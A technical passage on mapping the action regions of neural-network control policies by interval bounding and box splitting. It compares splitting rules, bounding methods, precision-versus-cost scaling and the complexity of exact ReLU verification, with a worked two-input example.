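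The search ends if the region contains no ties, repeated cuts shrink every side of the boxes, and the bounds approach the true margin as the boxes shrink. Without ties, the margin stays at least some fixed distance from zero over the whole region. Once the boxes are small enough that the error in the bounds is less than this distance, every box passes one of the two tests.

Bacci and Parker write in their paper that the program keeps splitting until it determines the action or reaches a given precision. The pseudocode in the paper and in Bacci's thesis omits the precision limit. To apply this limit, the program can check the longest side of the box before step 7. If that side is no longer than the limit, the program moves the box to a third list, for undecided boxes, instead of splitting it.

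With this check, the search always ends. For a precision limit of 0.01, eight halvings reduce each side of the square from 2 to about 0.008, so the program makes at most 16 successive cuts before it reaches the limit.

### Set inversion

With the precision limit added, the algorithm closely matches SIVIA ("set inversion via interval analysis"), which Jaulin and Walter (1993) describe in *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations*. SIVIA finds all the inputs for which a function's output lies in a given target set. Jaulin and Walter used it to find every set of model parameters that fits measured data within known error limits. They also used it to find all the parameter values, possibly including those of a controller, that make a system stable.

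For each box, SIVIA computes a range guaranteed to contain all of the function's outputs on that box. If the range lies entirely inside the target set, SIVIA adds the box to the feasible boxes. If the range lies entirely outside, it discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in two, or adds it to the indeterminate boxes if it has reached the width limit. To find an action region, the function is the margin and the target set is the negative numbers.

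The feasible boxes form an inner approximation of the true set, and adding the indeterminate boxes gives an outer approximation:

feasible boxes ⊆ true set ⊆ feasible boxes ∪ indeterminate boxes

Jaulin and Walter report that, under a few technical conditions, both approximations converge to the true set as the width limit goes to zero.

With a precision limit of 0.25 on the two-input policy, for example, the search bounds 41 boxes and ends with 21. The policy always takes Left in three of these and never takes it in eight, and the other ten are undecided. The three Left boxes cover 7.8% of the square, or 23.4% together with the undecided boxes. The exact share of the Left region, 14.6%, lies between the two.

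SIVIA's test differs slightly from Bacci and Parker's when a bound is exactly zero. If the margin runs from 0 to 0.25, SIVIA discards the box because the margin is never negative, but Bacci and Parker's test leaves the box undecided. Three of the ten undecided boxes have a lower bound of exactly zero, because they touch the boundary at a single corner. Labelling them "never Left" is correct if the controller breaks ties in favour of Right.

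If the rule favours Left, the program can instead accept a box as "always Left" when its upper bound is zero. This would settle two of the ten boxes, and it would have avoided the last cut in the worked search, where the upper bound was zero. The other five undecided boxes cross the boundary, so no change to the tests can settle them.

SIVIA keeps the waiting boxes in a stack and always takes the newest one. Jaulin and Walter found that the stack stays small even with many parameters. For example, if no box is more than 40 cuts from the starting box, at most 41 boxes are waiting at any time. Taking the oldest box first can leave far more boxes waiting, because the program works through all boxes of one size before it starts on the next. SIVIA's main limitation is its running time, which grows exponentially with the number of variables.

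### What an undecided box means

The policy may or may not change its action within an undecided box. With a precision limit of 0.5, the search in the worked example would have stopped at the box with an upper bound of zero and listed it as undecided, even though Left beats Right by at least 0.25 everywhere in it.

Running the network at a few states in the box can help show why the box is undecided. If the policy takes action a at one state and a different action at another, the boundary runs through the box and no bounding method can give the whole box a single label. Otherwise, a tighter bound or another cut may still settle the box.

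A finer precision limit usually shrinks the undecided area, but not when two actions tie over a whole region. If the constant 0.75 in Right's score were zero, both actions would score zero wherever both ReLUs are off, which is a quarter of the square. Bacci and Parker's strict tests would then leave at least that quarter undecided at any precision.

The program has to keep the undecided boxes. Bacci and Parker's pseudocode returns only the "sat" and "unsat" lists, so a program that reaches the precision limit and returns only these lists leaves gaps in the map, mainly along the boundaries between actions. States in these gaps can still occur when the controller runs, so a safety proof has to cover them. It can do this by considering every action that the bounds have not ruled out.

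A finer search can also start from the undecided boxes. With a limit of 0.5, the search on the two-input policy leaves five undecided boxes, which cover 31% of the square. To lower the limit to 0.25, the program only has to continue from these five boxes and can keep all its earlier decisions.

### One run per action or one run for all

Bacci and Parker run the search once for each action, but one run is enough for a policy with two actions. The margin of Right is the margin of Left with the opposite sign, so a box where the policy never takes Left is one where it always takes Right. A box that is undecided in one run would also be undecided in the other.

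With more actions, the separate runs cut the region in different ways. For the five actions of ACAS Xu, one would have to overlay five sets of boxes to get a complete map. A single run can build this map directly if the program records which actions are still possible in each box:

1. Start with all the actions in the list of possible actions.
2. For each pair of actions a and b in the list, bound the difference s_b − s_a. If its lower bound is above zero, b beats a everywhere in the box, so remove a.
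3. If only one action is left, the box is decided.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in two and pass the shortened list on to both halves.

Passing on the list is sound because an action that the policy never takes in a box is never taken in any part of that box. It also saves work, since five actions form ten pairs to bound, while two actions form only one. At the precision limit, the list shows which actions remain possible, for example that the policy turns left, either weakly or strongly, but never right.

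Comparing actions in pairs can leave an action in the list even though the policy never takes it, as in the earlier example with scores of 0, x + 0.5 and 0.5 − x. If the range is split at x = 0, a single competitor beats a throughout each half, so the comparison removes a from both lists.

When only one action matters, such as emergency braking, searching for that action alone takes less computation. The program can stop splitting a box as soon as it proves that the policy never brakes anywhere in it. A search for all actions would continue until it had also determined which of the other actions the policy takes in each part of the box.

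### Reusing work between related questions

Searches often return to states they have already analysed, because the boxes that the system moves into from step to step can overlap. Bacci and Parker store the boxes in an R*-tree, an index that quickly finds the stored boxes that overlap a new one. The program then analyses only the parts of the new box it has not visited before.

A program can also reuse part of a proof from a box it has not yet decided. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, do this for verifiers that split on ReLUs. Such a verifier tries combinations of ReLUs being on or off, and records a conflict whenever it proves a combination impossible. For instance, in the lower half of the two-input policy's square, Left's ReLU cannot be on while Right's is off. This conflict also holds in every smaller box inside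 the lower half.

Elsaleh and colleagues prove that a verifier can pass its conflicts on to a new question if three conditions hold:

- The network is the same.
- The new set of inputs lies inside the old one.
- The new set of outputs being searched for also lies inside the old one.

Cutting a box in two meets all three conditions, as long as the question about the output stays the same. The verifier loads the inherited conflicts into a SAT solver, a program for problems with true-or-false variables. The solver checks each new combination of ReLU states against these conflicts, and can rule out the combination immediately or infer that some other ReLU must be on or off.

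They tested this in Marabou on 491 questions about a spacecraft docking system with four state variables, controlled by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The questions came from training a second network to certify that the spacecraft docks safely. Whenever the verifier ran out of time on a box, it split the box in half across its longest side and tried both halves with a longer time limit. Reusing conflicts reduced the average time per question from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds and let the verifier answer all 491 questions, up from 489.

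The gains were smaller on other tasks. The speedup was 1.35 when the verifier searched for the largest change to an image that leaves a digit classifier's answer unchanged. In a search for a small set of pixels sufficient to determine a classifier's answer, the average set shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels.

Elsaleh and colleagues did not test the method on action regions, and the basic extraction algorithm could not use it without changes. That algorithm only bounds and cuts boxes, so it would also have to split on ReLUs inside each box to find and record impossible combinations of ReLU states. A run for a different action would check a different set of outputs, so it could not reuse every conflict, but it could reuse those that follow from the network and the box alone, such as the one in the lower half of the square.

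## Choosing where to split

The choice of cuts affects how many boxes the search has to bound, but not whether it labels them correctly. For example, if the first cut of the two-input policy's square is at x2 = 0, the policy always takes Right in the lower half, and the Planet relaxation decides that half without further cuts. A first cut at x1 = 0 leaves both actions in each half, so no bounding method can decide either half without cutting again. The policy takes Left at (−0.1, 1) and Right at (−1, −1) in the left half, and Left at (1, 1) and Right at (1, −1) in the right half.

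The poor cut does little harm here because the search cuts both halves at x2 = 0 next. With a precision limit of 0.25, the search bounds 43 boxes instead of 41. The harm can grow quickly in a deeper search, because each useless cut doubles the number of boxes in which the search has to make the next useful cut. After ten useless cuts in a row, it has to make the useful cut 1,024 times.

### The longest edge

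So far the search has halved the longest side of each box. If variable i runs from l_i to u_i, the program picks the variable with the largest u_i − l_i and cuts at the midpoint, (l_i + u_i)/2. This rule takes almost no computation and keeps every side shrinking, which is necessary for the search to finish.

The rule doesn't depend on the network, so it can select a variable that is useless to split. The two-input square has equal sides, so the tie-breaking rule alone determines whether the first cut settles half the square or none of it.

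Which side is longest also depends on the units. In cart-pole, the observed position spans 9.6 units and the pole's angle spans 48 degrees, or about 0.84 radians. Suppose the rule halves the longer of these two sides. With the angle in degrees, it cuts the angle three times before it first cuts the position. With the angle in radians, it cuts the position four times before it first cuts the angle, even though the policy is the same. Dividing each side by the variable's full range removes the dependence on units but treats all variables as equally important.

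Suppose the two-input policy also received a third variable, between −1 and 1, that had no effect on its output. The longest-edge rule would cut this variable as often as the others. At a precision limit of 0.25, each of the ten undecided boxes would become eight, one for each slice of the third variable, and none of the extra cuts would help determine which action the policy takes.

### Influence scores

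ReluVal, the verifier based on symbolic intervals, avoids this by estimating how strongly each variable affects the output. Wang and colleagues multiply the steepest possible slope of the output along a variable by the width of the box in that direction:

influence of x_j = (largest possible |∂output/∂x_j| in the box) × (u_j − l_j)

To bound the slopes, the program records the state of each ReLU during the bounding pass. A ReLU that is on throughout the region has slope 1, one that is off throughout has slope 0, and an unstable one has a slope between 0 and 1. The program passes these slope intervals backwards through the network, starting from the output weights. A single backward pass gives the influence of every variable. The program then halves the side with the highest influence.

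In the two-input policy, both ReLUs are unstable over the whole square. The margin for Left has a slope between −1 and 1 along x1, and between −2 and 0 along x2. Both sides have length 2, so the influence is 2 for x1 and 4 for x2. The rule therefore cuts x2 first, which settles half the square. If the search uses this rule throughout, chooses only among sides still longer than 0.25, and cuts x1 when the influences tie, it bounds 37 boxes. With the longest-edge rule, it bounds 41, even if it also cuts x2 first.

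Changing a variable's units doesn't affect its influence. If x2 were measured in units half as large, its side would be twice as long and its slope half as steep. A variable that doesn't affect the network's output has an influence of zero, so the program never has to cut it.

An implementation has to take the absolute value of the slope. Wang and colleagues' formula does so, but their pseudocode multiplies the width only by the slope's upper limit. For the margin of Left, x1 then scores 2 and x2 scores 0, so the program would cut x1 first and settle nothing. For the margin of Right, where all the signs are reversed, the same pseudocode would cut x2.

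Wang and colleagues compared choosing cuts by influence score with cutting the variables in a fixed order. Using the scores reduced the average depth of the search by 10.85% and the running time by up to 96.04%. A small change in depth can save this much time because the number of boxes can double with every level. In a full tree 40 cuts deep, removing 10.85% of the levels would leave about one-twentieth of the boxes. Wang and colleagues did not compare the scores with the longest-edge rule, so the gain over that rule could be smaller.

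The slope limits can also show that the output only rises or only falls along a variable. ReluVal then checks only the two ends of that variable's interval, without splitting it. In the two-input policy, the margin for Left never rises as x2 grows, so its minimum over any box lies on the top edge. For the lower half of the square, that edge is x2 = 0, and bounding the margin only there raises the Planet relaxation's lower bound from 0.083 to 0.25. Wang and colleagues found that these checks reduced the average running time by 16.91% but hardly changed the depth of the search.

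Influence scores become less reliable when many ReLUs are unstable, because the slope limits treat each ReLU separately. For example, ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1) is always zero, but if x1 can have either sign, the calculation puts the slope between −1 and 1, and the program may cut x1 needlessly. The number of unstable ReLUs is highest for large boxes in deep networks, so the scores tend to be least accurate for the first few cuts.

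### Trying every variable

Instead of estimating a variable's effect, the program can try out each cut. Bunel and colleagues do this in a method called BaBSB. For each variable i, it halves the box and computes a fast lower bound on the output over each half, f_i0 and f_i1. It then makes the cut that maximises

min(f_i0, f_i1)

which is the bound on the worse half. The fast bounds come from one backward pass each. They are too loose to settle many boxes, but they only have to rank the cuts. After choosing one, BaBSB bounds the two new boxes properly with linear programs.

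With n variables, this takes 2n trial bounds for each split. That is eight for cart-pole, which has four variables, and ten for ACAS Xu, which has five. An image classifier with 784 inputs would need 1,568, so the method is impractical for images.

On the two-input square, the trial bounds on the margin for Left are:

| Cut | Lower bound on each half | Worse half | Better half |
|---|---|---|---|
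| x1 = 0 | −0.583 (left), −1.25 (right) | −1.25 | −0.583 |
| x2 = 0 | −0.25 (lower), −1.25 (upper) | −1.25 | −0.25 |

BaBSB's criterion gives a tie that tighter bounds would not break. Whichever variable the program splits, one half keeps the corner (1, 1), where the true margin is −1.25, so no sound lower bound on that half can be higher than −1.25.

The criterion suits Bunel and colleagues' question, which is whether the output is positive everywhere. To prove that it is, the program has to raise the bound on every part, so the worst part matters most. A map needs a different criterion, because settling one half is useful even if the other stays open. Bunel and colleagues mention the larger of the two bounds as an alternative, and it correctly picks x2 on the square.

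Choosing cuts by the larger lower bound favours those that help prove the policy never takes Left. To find boxes where the policy always takes Left, the program also needs upper bounds. A rule for mapping could compute both bounds for every trial half and give priority to cuts where the bounds prove that the policy always or never takes Left in at least one half. This doubles the number of trial bounds, which is still practical with four or five variables.

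### Sensitivity of the unstable ReLUs

Unstable ReLUs make the bounds loose, so another approach is to split the box along the variable that does most to stabilise these ReLUs. Bunel and colleagues describe such a rule from *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) by Royo and colleagues. It measures how sensitive each unstable ReLU's limits are to changes in the box.

In linear programming, a constraint's shadow price is the rate at which the optimal value changes as the constraint moves. If the analysis uses linear programming to compute the limits of a ReLU's input, the shadow price of each side of the box shows how fast those limits would tighten as that side moved inwards. Standard solvers return shadow prices with the solution, so the scores take little extra computation. With a faster bounding method, the analysis would have to estimate these rates separately.

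In the two-input policy, the inputs to the two ReLUs are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Moving any side of the square by 0.1 shifts one bound on each ReLU's input by 0.1, so a score that adds up these sensitivities is the same for both variables. Unlike this sum, the influence scores reflect that the two ReLUs reinforce each other along x2 and work against each other along x1.

A shadow price is also a local rate, and halving a side of the box is a large enough change that the rate can be very different at the midpoint.

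### Where along the edge to cut

All the rules so far can cut at the midpoint. Halving makes the search depth easy to predict and never creates thin slices, but the midpoint doesn't depend on where the policy changes its action.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, only one input varies, so the only choice is where to split it. They checked whether an ACAS Xu network advises a strong right turn at distances from 400 to 10,000, with the other four inputs fixed. ReluVal divided the range into 262,144 (2^18) pieces. It proved that the network advises the turn from 400 to 6,402.36 and found violations from there to 10,000. A search that stopped splitting each piece once it was settled would need only a few dozen pieces, if the bounds were tight enough to settle every piece away from the boundary.

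Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use samples to choose both the variable and the position of the cut. Their policies pick actions at random, with probabilities that the network computes from the state. A single action per piece is therefore not their goal. They split a set of states until the probability of each action varies by less than a chosen threshold within every piece. Each split works as follows:

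1. Draw 1,000 states at random from the piece and run the network on each.
2. Find the action whose probability varies most across the sample.
3. For each direction in which a cut is allowed, sort the sampled states along it. For a box, these directions are the state variables.
4. Try a cut between each pair of neighbouring states. Label one side 1 (the action) and the other 0 (any other action), and measure how well these labels match the network's probabilities.
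5. Make the best cut found in any direction.

The measure in step 4 is the binary cross-entropy. With Y_s for the label of state s, P_s for the probability that the network gives the action there, and N for the number of states, it is

H = −(1/N) Σ [Y_s log P_s + (1 − Y_s) log(1 − P_s)]

Lower values mean a better match. If nearly all the sampled probabilities are alike, the few different ones have little effect on H, so Bacci and Parker weight the samples according to how common their probabilities are. They also set a minimum thickness for each slice, because a cut right beside the edge of the piece would create a very thin slice and the search would make hardly any progress.

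If the two-input policy chose randomly through a softmax, the result could be calculated exactly. For Left, log(P/(1 − P)) would be the margin for Left with its sign reversed, so H would be smallest when the Left side of the cut contained exactly those slices of the square whose average margin is negative. At height x2, the margin averaged over x1 is 0.75 − x2, so with many evenly spread, unweighted samples, the rule cuts at x2 = 0.75. Averaged over x2, the margin is 0.75 for every x1, so no cut along x1 helps.

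This picks the right variable, but cutting at 0.75 leaves more than one action on each side. The upper slice contains (−1, 1), where the policy takes Right, and the lower slice contains (1, 0.5), where it takes Left. The cut separates the actions well on average, but a map of a deterministic policy must be divided into parts with only one action each.

Entropy, a measure used in decision-tree learning, suits this purpose better. The program labels each state with the action the policy takes there, then chooses the cut that leaves the actions least mixed within the two parts. On the square, it cuts at x2 = 0.375, the height of the bend in the boundary. The policy takes Right everywhere below this line, which is 69% of the square. With a finite sample, the program should place the cut slightly lower, because even a sliver of Left states in the lower part would prevent it from proving that the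 policy always takes Right there.

Even if a cut separates the actions perfectly, the bounds may not be able to prove it. Over the part of the square below x2 = 0.375, the Planet relaxation proves only that the margin for Left is at least −0.37, so that part needs further cuts. The highest cut for which this relaxation decides the lower part without further cuts is at about x2 = 0.07, so the midpoint is almost the best choice for this bounding method.

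Sampling takes more computation than interval bounds, which take the least of any bounds. For the cart-pole network, 1,000 runs need about 8.6 million multiplications, as many as 500 interval bounds. Bacci and Parker compute their final bounds with mixed-integer linear programming, which takes much more computation. They skip those bounds and split the piece whenever the samples alone show too wide a range of probabilities. The same shortcut works for a deterministic policy when two sampled states have different actions.

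If the controller takes the same action in all the sampled states, the samples don't show where to cut, and the program needs one of the other rules. Bacci and Parker vary the shape of the pieces and the probability threshold in their experiments, but not the splitting rule, so their results don't show how much work is saved by using samples to choose the cuts.

### A comparison on collision avoidance

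In 2020, Bunel and colleagues measured the effect of the splitting rule on 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50. Each method ran on a single processor core, with a limit of two hours and 20 GB of memory per property.

BaBSB solved 185 of the properties (98.40%) within one hour. Reluplex solved 149 (79.26%) within two hours, and BaBSB reached that number about a hundred times faster. The gap doesn't reflect the splitting rule alone, because BaBSB also uses tighter bounds and ran with a potentially faster linear programming solver.

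The comparison with BaB, which halves the longest side, isolates the rule. BaB is otherwise identical to BaBSB. Bunel and colleagues plot its success rate as a curve without stating a figure, but they attribute a significant part of BaBSB's lead to the choice of cuts. On a subset of 20 properties, BaBSB needed about a tenth as many subproblems as BaB. They also report how long each method spent on a subproblem:

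| Method | How it splits | Average time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | input with the best trial bounds | 1.81 s |
| BaB | longest input side | 2.11 s |
| reluBaB | first unstable ReLU | 1.69 s |
| Reluplex | ReLUs that needed frequent correction | 0.30 s |
| MIPplanet | left to a general-purpose solver | 0.017 s |
| Planet | ReLUs, without a priority rule | 0.0015 s |

The trial bounds did not make BaBSB slower per box than BaB, because the linear programs take most of the time. With a method as fast as interval bound propagation, ten trial bounds would take several times as long as bounding the box itself, so the cuts would have to remove a large share of the boxes to be worthwhile.

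The tenfold reduction may not carry over to mapping. All 188 properties are yes-or-no questions, whereas a map also has to cover the boxes around the boundary. BaBSB's criterion can tie on those boxes, as it does on the two-input square.

### Splitting on inputs or on ReLUs

Reluplex, Planet and reluBaB split on whether an unstable ReLU is on or off instead of cutting the box. In each subproblem, an exact linear formula replaces that ReLU's triangle relaxation. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the problem is linear, so the search always ends, even without a precision limit.

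For the two-input policy, splitting Left's ReLU works as well as the best input cut. When that ReLU is off, Left scores 0 and Right scores at least 0.75, so the policy takes Right throughout the half of the square where x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Splitting Right's ReLU in the other half makes the margin linear in each piece. These two splits are enough to find the exact boundary, whereas input splitting always leaves undecided boxes beside the boundary's diagonal part.

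These pieces are triangles, and deeper networks produce more complicated shapes. A condition on a second-layer ReLU can describe a bent or disconnected set of states unless the first layer's activation pattern is already fixed. Such pieces work for a yes-or-no proof, but they are harder to store, compare and move through the system's dynamics than boxes, which need only two numbers per variable.

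Input splitting has other practical advantages over splitting on ReLUs. Both halves of a box always contain states, whereas a combination of active and inactive ReLUs may be impossible, and the program has to detect this. A smaller box also tightens the bounds on neurons in every layer, while fixing a ReLU may not tighten the bounds in the layers before it.

The choice between splitting inputs and splitting ReLUs usually depends most on the number of inputs. Cutting every input once produces 16 boxes for cart-pole and 32 for ACAS Xu, but about 10^236 for an image with 784 pixels. Bunel and colleagues therefore developed BaBSR, which scores ReLUs instead of inputs. The score estimates how much fixing a ReLU's state would raise the lower bound. It depends mainly on the height of the ReLU's triangle at zero, −u·l/(u − l), and on the weight with which the ReLU affects the output. One backward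 pass scores every ReLU. On the two-input square, Left's ReLU scores 1 and Right's scores 0, so BaBSR splits Left's, which settles half the square.

The tests used two digit classifiers with 784 inputs, one with 1,226 ReLUs and one with 4,804. With a limit of 100 seconds, Planet, Reluplex and reluBaB solved none of the easier properties, and BaBSB solved only some. BaBSR had the best overall results on both networks. It fell slightly behind the general-purpose solver on the hardest properties of the smaller network, possibly because its estimates become less accurate after many splits.

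For small controllers, the choice is less clear. On the ACAS Xu properties, BaB and reluBaB performed similarly, so replacing ReLU splits with input splits gained little by itself. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, an earlier version of the study, that input splits helped indirectly. Splitting an input produces ordinary boxes, and the fast bounds that BaBSB uses to compare splits were designed for problems over boxes.

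Input splitting can perform worse than ReLU splitting even when a network has few inputs. Bunel and colleagues built 81 test problems with 5, 10 or 25 inputs, in which two identical halves of a network cancel out and leave a constant output. BaB and BaBSB, which split inputs, performed worst on these. The bounding methods relax each ReLU separately and so miss the cancellation, which input splitting recovers only gradually. Fixing the state of one ReLU also determines the state of the matching ReLU in the other half. Trained controllers are unlikely to contain exact copies, but the two scores of a two-action policy may depend on many of the same neurons.

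A mapping program can combine both kinds of split by cutting the inputs, so that the final map consists of boxes, and splitting ReLUs only inside a box that the bounds leave undecided. If splitting ReLUs proves that the policy takes one action throughout the box, the program keeps the box whole, but if it shows that the policy takes two, the program has to cut the box along an input.

### Lookahead and learned rules

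BaBSB uses its trial bounds to approximate strong branching, a lookahead rule from integer programming, with less computation. Strong branching computes full bounds for every possible split and chooses the best split. It usually leads to very few branches, but in a network with thousands of unstable ReLUs, every decision would require thousands of pairs of full bounds.

Strong branching is much more practical with a handful of inputs. With four inputs, the program bounds four pairs of halves at each split, including the one pair it would have to bound anyway. This is about four times as much bounding as a simple rule needs, so strong branching saves time if it produces less than a quarter as many boxes. Several processors can also bound the trial halves at the same time. On the two-input square, the full bounds immediately show that only the cut at x2 = 0 settles a half.

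For large networks, a program can learn to imitate strong branching. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) does this with a graph neural network, which takes a graph as its input. The graph is the network under analysis, with a node for each input, ReLU and output and an edge for each weight. Each node starts with information such as its current limits and its values in the linear program's solution. The graph network passes this information forwards and backwards through the layers, then scores every possible split.

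On several convolutional networks, the learned rule roughly halved both the number of branches and the running time compared with the best hand-designed rule. Because the same parameters apply at every layer, a rule trained on small networks and easy properties also worked on larger networks and harder properties. The learned rule sometimes chooses poor splits, so Lu and Kumar added a way to keep training it during a search.

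Their results concern yes-or-no properties of networks much larger than a typical controller. A rule for mapping would have to be trained to favor splits that settle one part of a box, because a rule that imitates BaBSB's criterion would produce the same ties. Bunel and colleagues also point out that training such rules in advance takes a lot of computation. A single map can require thousands of similar decisions about the same network, which could justify the training, but with only four or five inputs, strong branching is already practical, and the learned rule would have to outperform it.

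## How precision and running time scale

A good splitting rule reduces the number of boxes, but the precision limit usually affects running time more. Most boxes in a fine search lie along the boundary between actions, and their number multiplies each time the limit is halved.

### The cost of halving the limit

Suppose the bounds on a box of width w err by at most K·w, for some constant K. Wang and colleagues' guarantee for interval bounds has this form. An undecided box has a lower bound of at most zero and an upper bound of at least zero, so the margin's true minimum is at most K·w and its true maximum is at least −K·w. Since the margin is continuous, it comes within K·w of zero somewhere in the box. The bounds therefore decide every box in which the margin stays more than K·w from zero.

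Suppose also that the margin changes by at least g per unit of distance from the boundary. States where the margin is within K·w of zero then lie within K·w/g of the boundary. An undecided box contains such a state and extends at most w√d beyond it, where d is the number of state variables. All the undecided boxes therefore fit in a layer around the boundary. With A for the boundary's area (its length, if d = 2), this gives roughly

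undecided volume ≤ 2·A·(K/g + √d)·w

number of undecided boxes ≤ 2·A·(K/g + √d)·w^−(d−1)

The second line is the first divided by w^d, the volume of one box. Halving w halves the undecided volume in any number of dimensions, but it multiplies the number of undecided boxes by 2^(d−1), which is 2 with two variables, 8 with cart-pole's four and 16 with ACAS Xu's five. Reducing the undecided volume to a tenth takes 10 times as many undecided boxes with two variables and 1,000 times as many with four.

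The two-input policy follows this pattern. The table uses the Planet relaxation and the same order of cuts as the earlier search.

| Precision limit | Boxes bounded | Undecided boxes | Undecided share of the square | Limits on the Left region's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 5 | 31.3% | 0% to 31.3% |
| 0.25 | 41 | 10 | 15.6% | 7.8% to 23.4% |
| 0.125 | 91 | 25 | 9.8% | 10.2% to 19.9% |
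| 0.0625 | 221 | 50 | 4.9% | 12.3% to 17.2% |
| 0.03125 | 481 | 100 | 2.4% | 13.5% to 15.9% |

The number of undecided boxes doubles at every step except one. The exception is at a limit of 0.125, where a cut lands exactly on the horizontal part of the boundary for the first time, so the boxes on both sides of the cut contain ties and stay undecided.

The estimate depends on the boundary having a finite area and the margin not flattening out near it. In a bounded region, a ReLU network's boundary consists of finitely many flat pieces, so its area is finite unless two actions tie over a whole subregion. The slope g is then positive, but it can be very small. If g is 0.01 and K is 1, the layer extends 100 box widths to each side of the boundary. Until the boxes are much narrower than a hundredth of the region's width, most of them can stay undecided, and each halving of the box width multiplies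 the number of undecided boxes by nearly 2^d.

### When bounds become exact

Linear relaxations are exact on a box without unstable ReLUs. Every point in the box has the same activation pattern, so no triangles are needed and the margin is affine. The margin's minimum and maximum lie at corners of the box, and both the linear program and back-substitution find them. Such a box stays undecided only if it contains a tie.

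Interval bounds can stay loose no matter how small the box is. Along the horizontal part of the two-input policy's boundary, both ReLUs are on and the margin for Left is 0.75 − 2·x2. This margin varies by 2w over a box of width w, but interval propagation gives a range of 4w because it bounds the two scores separately. It therefore leaves a box undecided if the box's centre is within w of the boundary, while exact bounds would leave it undecided only within w/2. The layer of undecided boxes is about twice as thick as with exact bounds at every precision.

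As w shrinks, boxes with unstable ReLUs make up a smaller share of the boxes along the boundary. The surfaces where ReLUs switch usually cross the boundary in sets with one dimension less than the boundary, so the number of boxes around these crossings grows only like w^−(d−2). In the two-input policy, the only crossing is the bend at (0.375, 0.375).

For a larger network, this advantage may appear only when boxes are very small. As a rough example, if cart-pole's variables are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and each of its 192 ReLUs switches along one flat surface perpendicular to an axis, a box of width w meets about 192·w of these surfaces on average. Boxes without unstable ReLUs therefore become common only when w is near 1/192. A boundary that spans the region passes through about 192³, or 7 million, boxes of that width. Slanted surfaces would cross more boxes, but ReLUs that never switch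 in the region are stable in every box.

### Many cheap boxes or a few expensive ones

If one method's error constant K is r times larger than another's, its boxes must be about r times narrower to leave the same volume undecided, so it ends with about r^d times as many undecided boxes. This assumes that most of the layer's thickness comes from the error of the bounds rather than the size of the boxes.

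Suppose bounding a cart-pole box takes 10,000 times as long with linear programs as with interval propagation. Cart-pole has four variables, so intervals are faster overall only if their K is less than 10 times larger, because 10⁴ is 10,000. With two variables, their K could be up to 100 times larger.

Interval bounds get looser as a network gets deeper. A neuron with 64 inputs and weights of ±0.1 turns input intervals of width w into an output interval of width 6.4w. Two such layers multiply the width by about 41. A neuron's true range is usually much narrower, because its inputs depend on the same few state variables and their contributions partly cancel.

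Bounds that take little computation suit graphics processors, which can propagate thousands of boxes at once. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) presents ProVe, a tool built on this idea. ProVe stores the boxes as rows of a matrix and halves them all with one matrix multiplication. It then computes interval bounds for every box in parallel and repeats the process on the undecided boxes.

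On 15 standard ACAS Xu properties, ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total, compared with 25,527 seconds for Neurify, a verifier that uses linear relaxation. One property accounts for three-quarters of Neurify's time, and without it ProVe's speedup falls from 22 times to 7.5 times. ProVe was slower on four properties, which Corsi and colleagues attribute to the time it takes to load data onto the graphics processor. They chose simple intervals partly because tighter methods were hard to run in parallel, but that reason is now much weaker because α-CROWN, a tighter method, runs efficiently on the same hardware.

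A faster processor doesn't change how the running time grows. A 22-fold speedup allows about one and a half more halvings in the same time with four variables, and about one more with five.

ProVe stops splitting at a precision ε. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as sound and "ε-complete", and notes that it can use a tighter verifier, such as Neurify, for each box. Anyone using the splitting formula printed in 2021 for a map first needs to correct it so that the two halves of each interval meet. For an interval from a to b, with b positive, the printed formula ends the lower half at the midpoint minus ε·b and starts the upper half at the midpoint plus ε·b, so the program never examines the strip between them.

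### Why no method is fast on every network

Deciding whether a policy ever takes action a in a box is NP-complete. The problem is in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where a proposed solution is quick to check, because running the network once on a proposed state shows whether the policy takes action a there. It is NP-complete because every other problem in NP can also be quickly translated into it, so a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for all of them.

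The standard proof translates 3-SAT, the problem of making a list of clauses true, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact version with one network input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Each clause gets four ReLUs:

- For each of its three terms, one ReLU computes ReLU(term − 1/2) and enters the output with weight 2/3.
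- The fourth computes ReLU(average of the three terms − 1/3) and enters with weight −1.

If one term is true (1) and the others are false (0), the clause adds 1/3 to the output. With two true terms, the first three ReLUs add 2/3 and the fourth subtracts 1/3. With three true terms, the first three ReLUs add 1 and the fourth subtracts 2/3. The clause therefore adds 1/3 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Fractional inputs can't produce a higher maximum, because rounding each input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. With m clauses, the output reaches m/3 exactly when some assignment makes them all true.

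Assuming that randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems efficiently, Soltanalian proves that such networks can be hard to verify even when their weights are not carefully chosen. If random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is added to every weight and constant, no exact verifier is fast on average for every starting network. The result concerns the worst starting network and doesn't show that trained controllers are hard to verify.

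The construction needs as many inputs as the formula has variables, so it does not rule out a fast method for networks with only a few inputs. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units has at most on the order of n^(h·d) linear regions, and a program can check them one by one. For fixed d and h, this takes time polynomial in n. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held conjecture about how hard 3-SAT is.

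For the cart-pole network, n^(h·d) is 64¹², or about 5 × 10²¹. Each additional state variable would multiply this by 262,144, and doubling the width of the layers would multiply it by 4,096. The earlier estimate for typical networks of this size was about 1.4 billion regions, so the worst case is a poor guide to how many regions a particular controller has.

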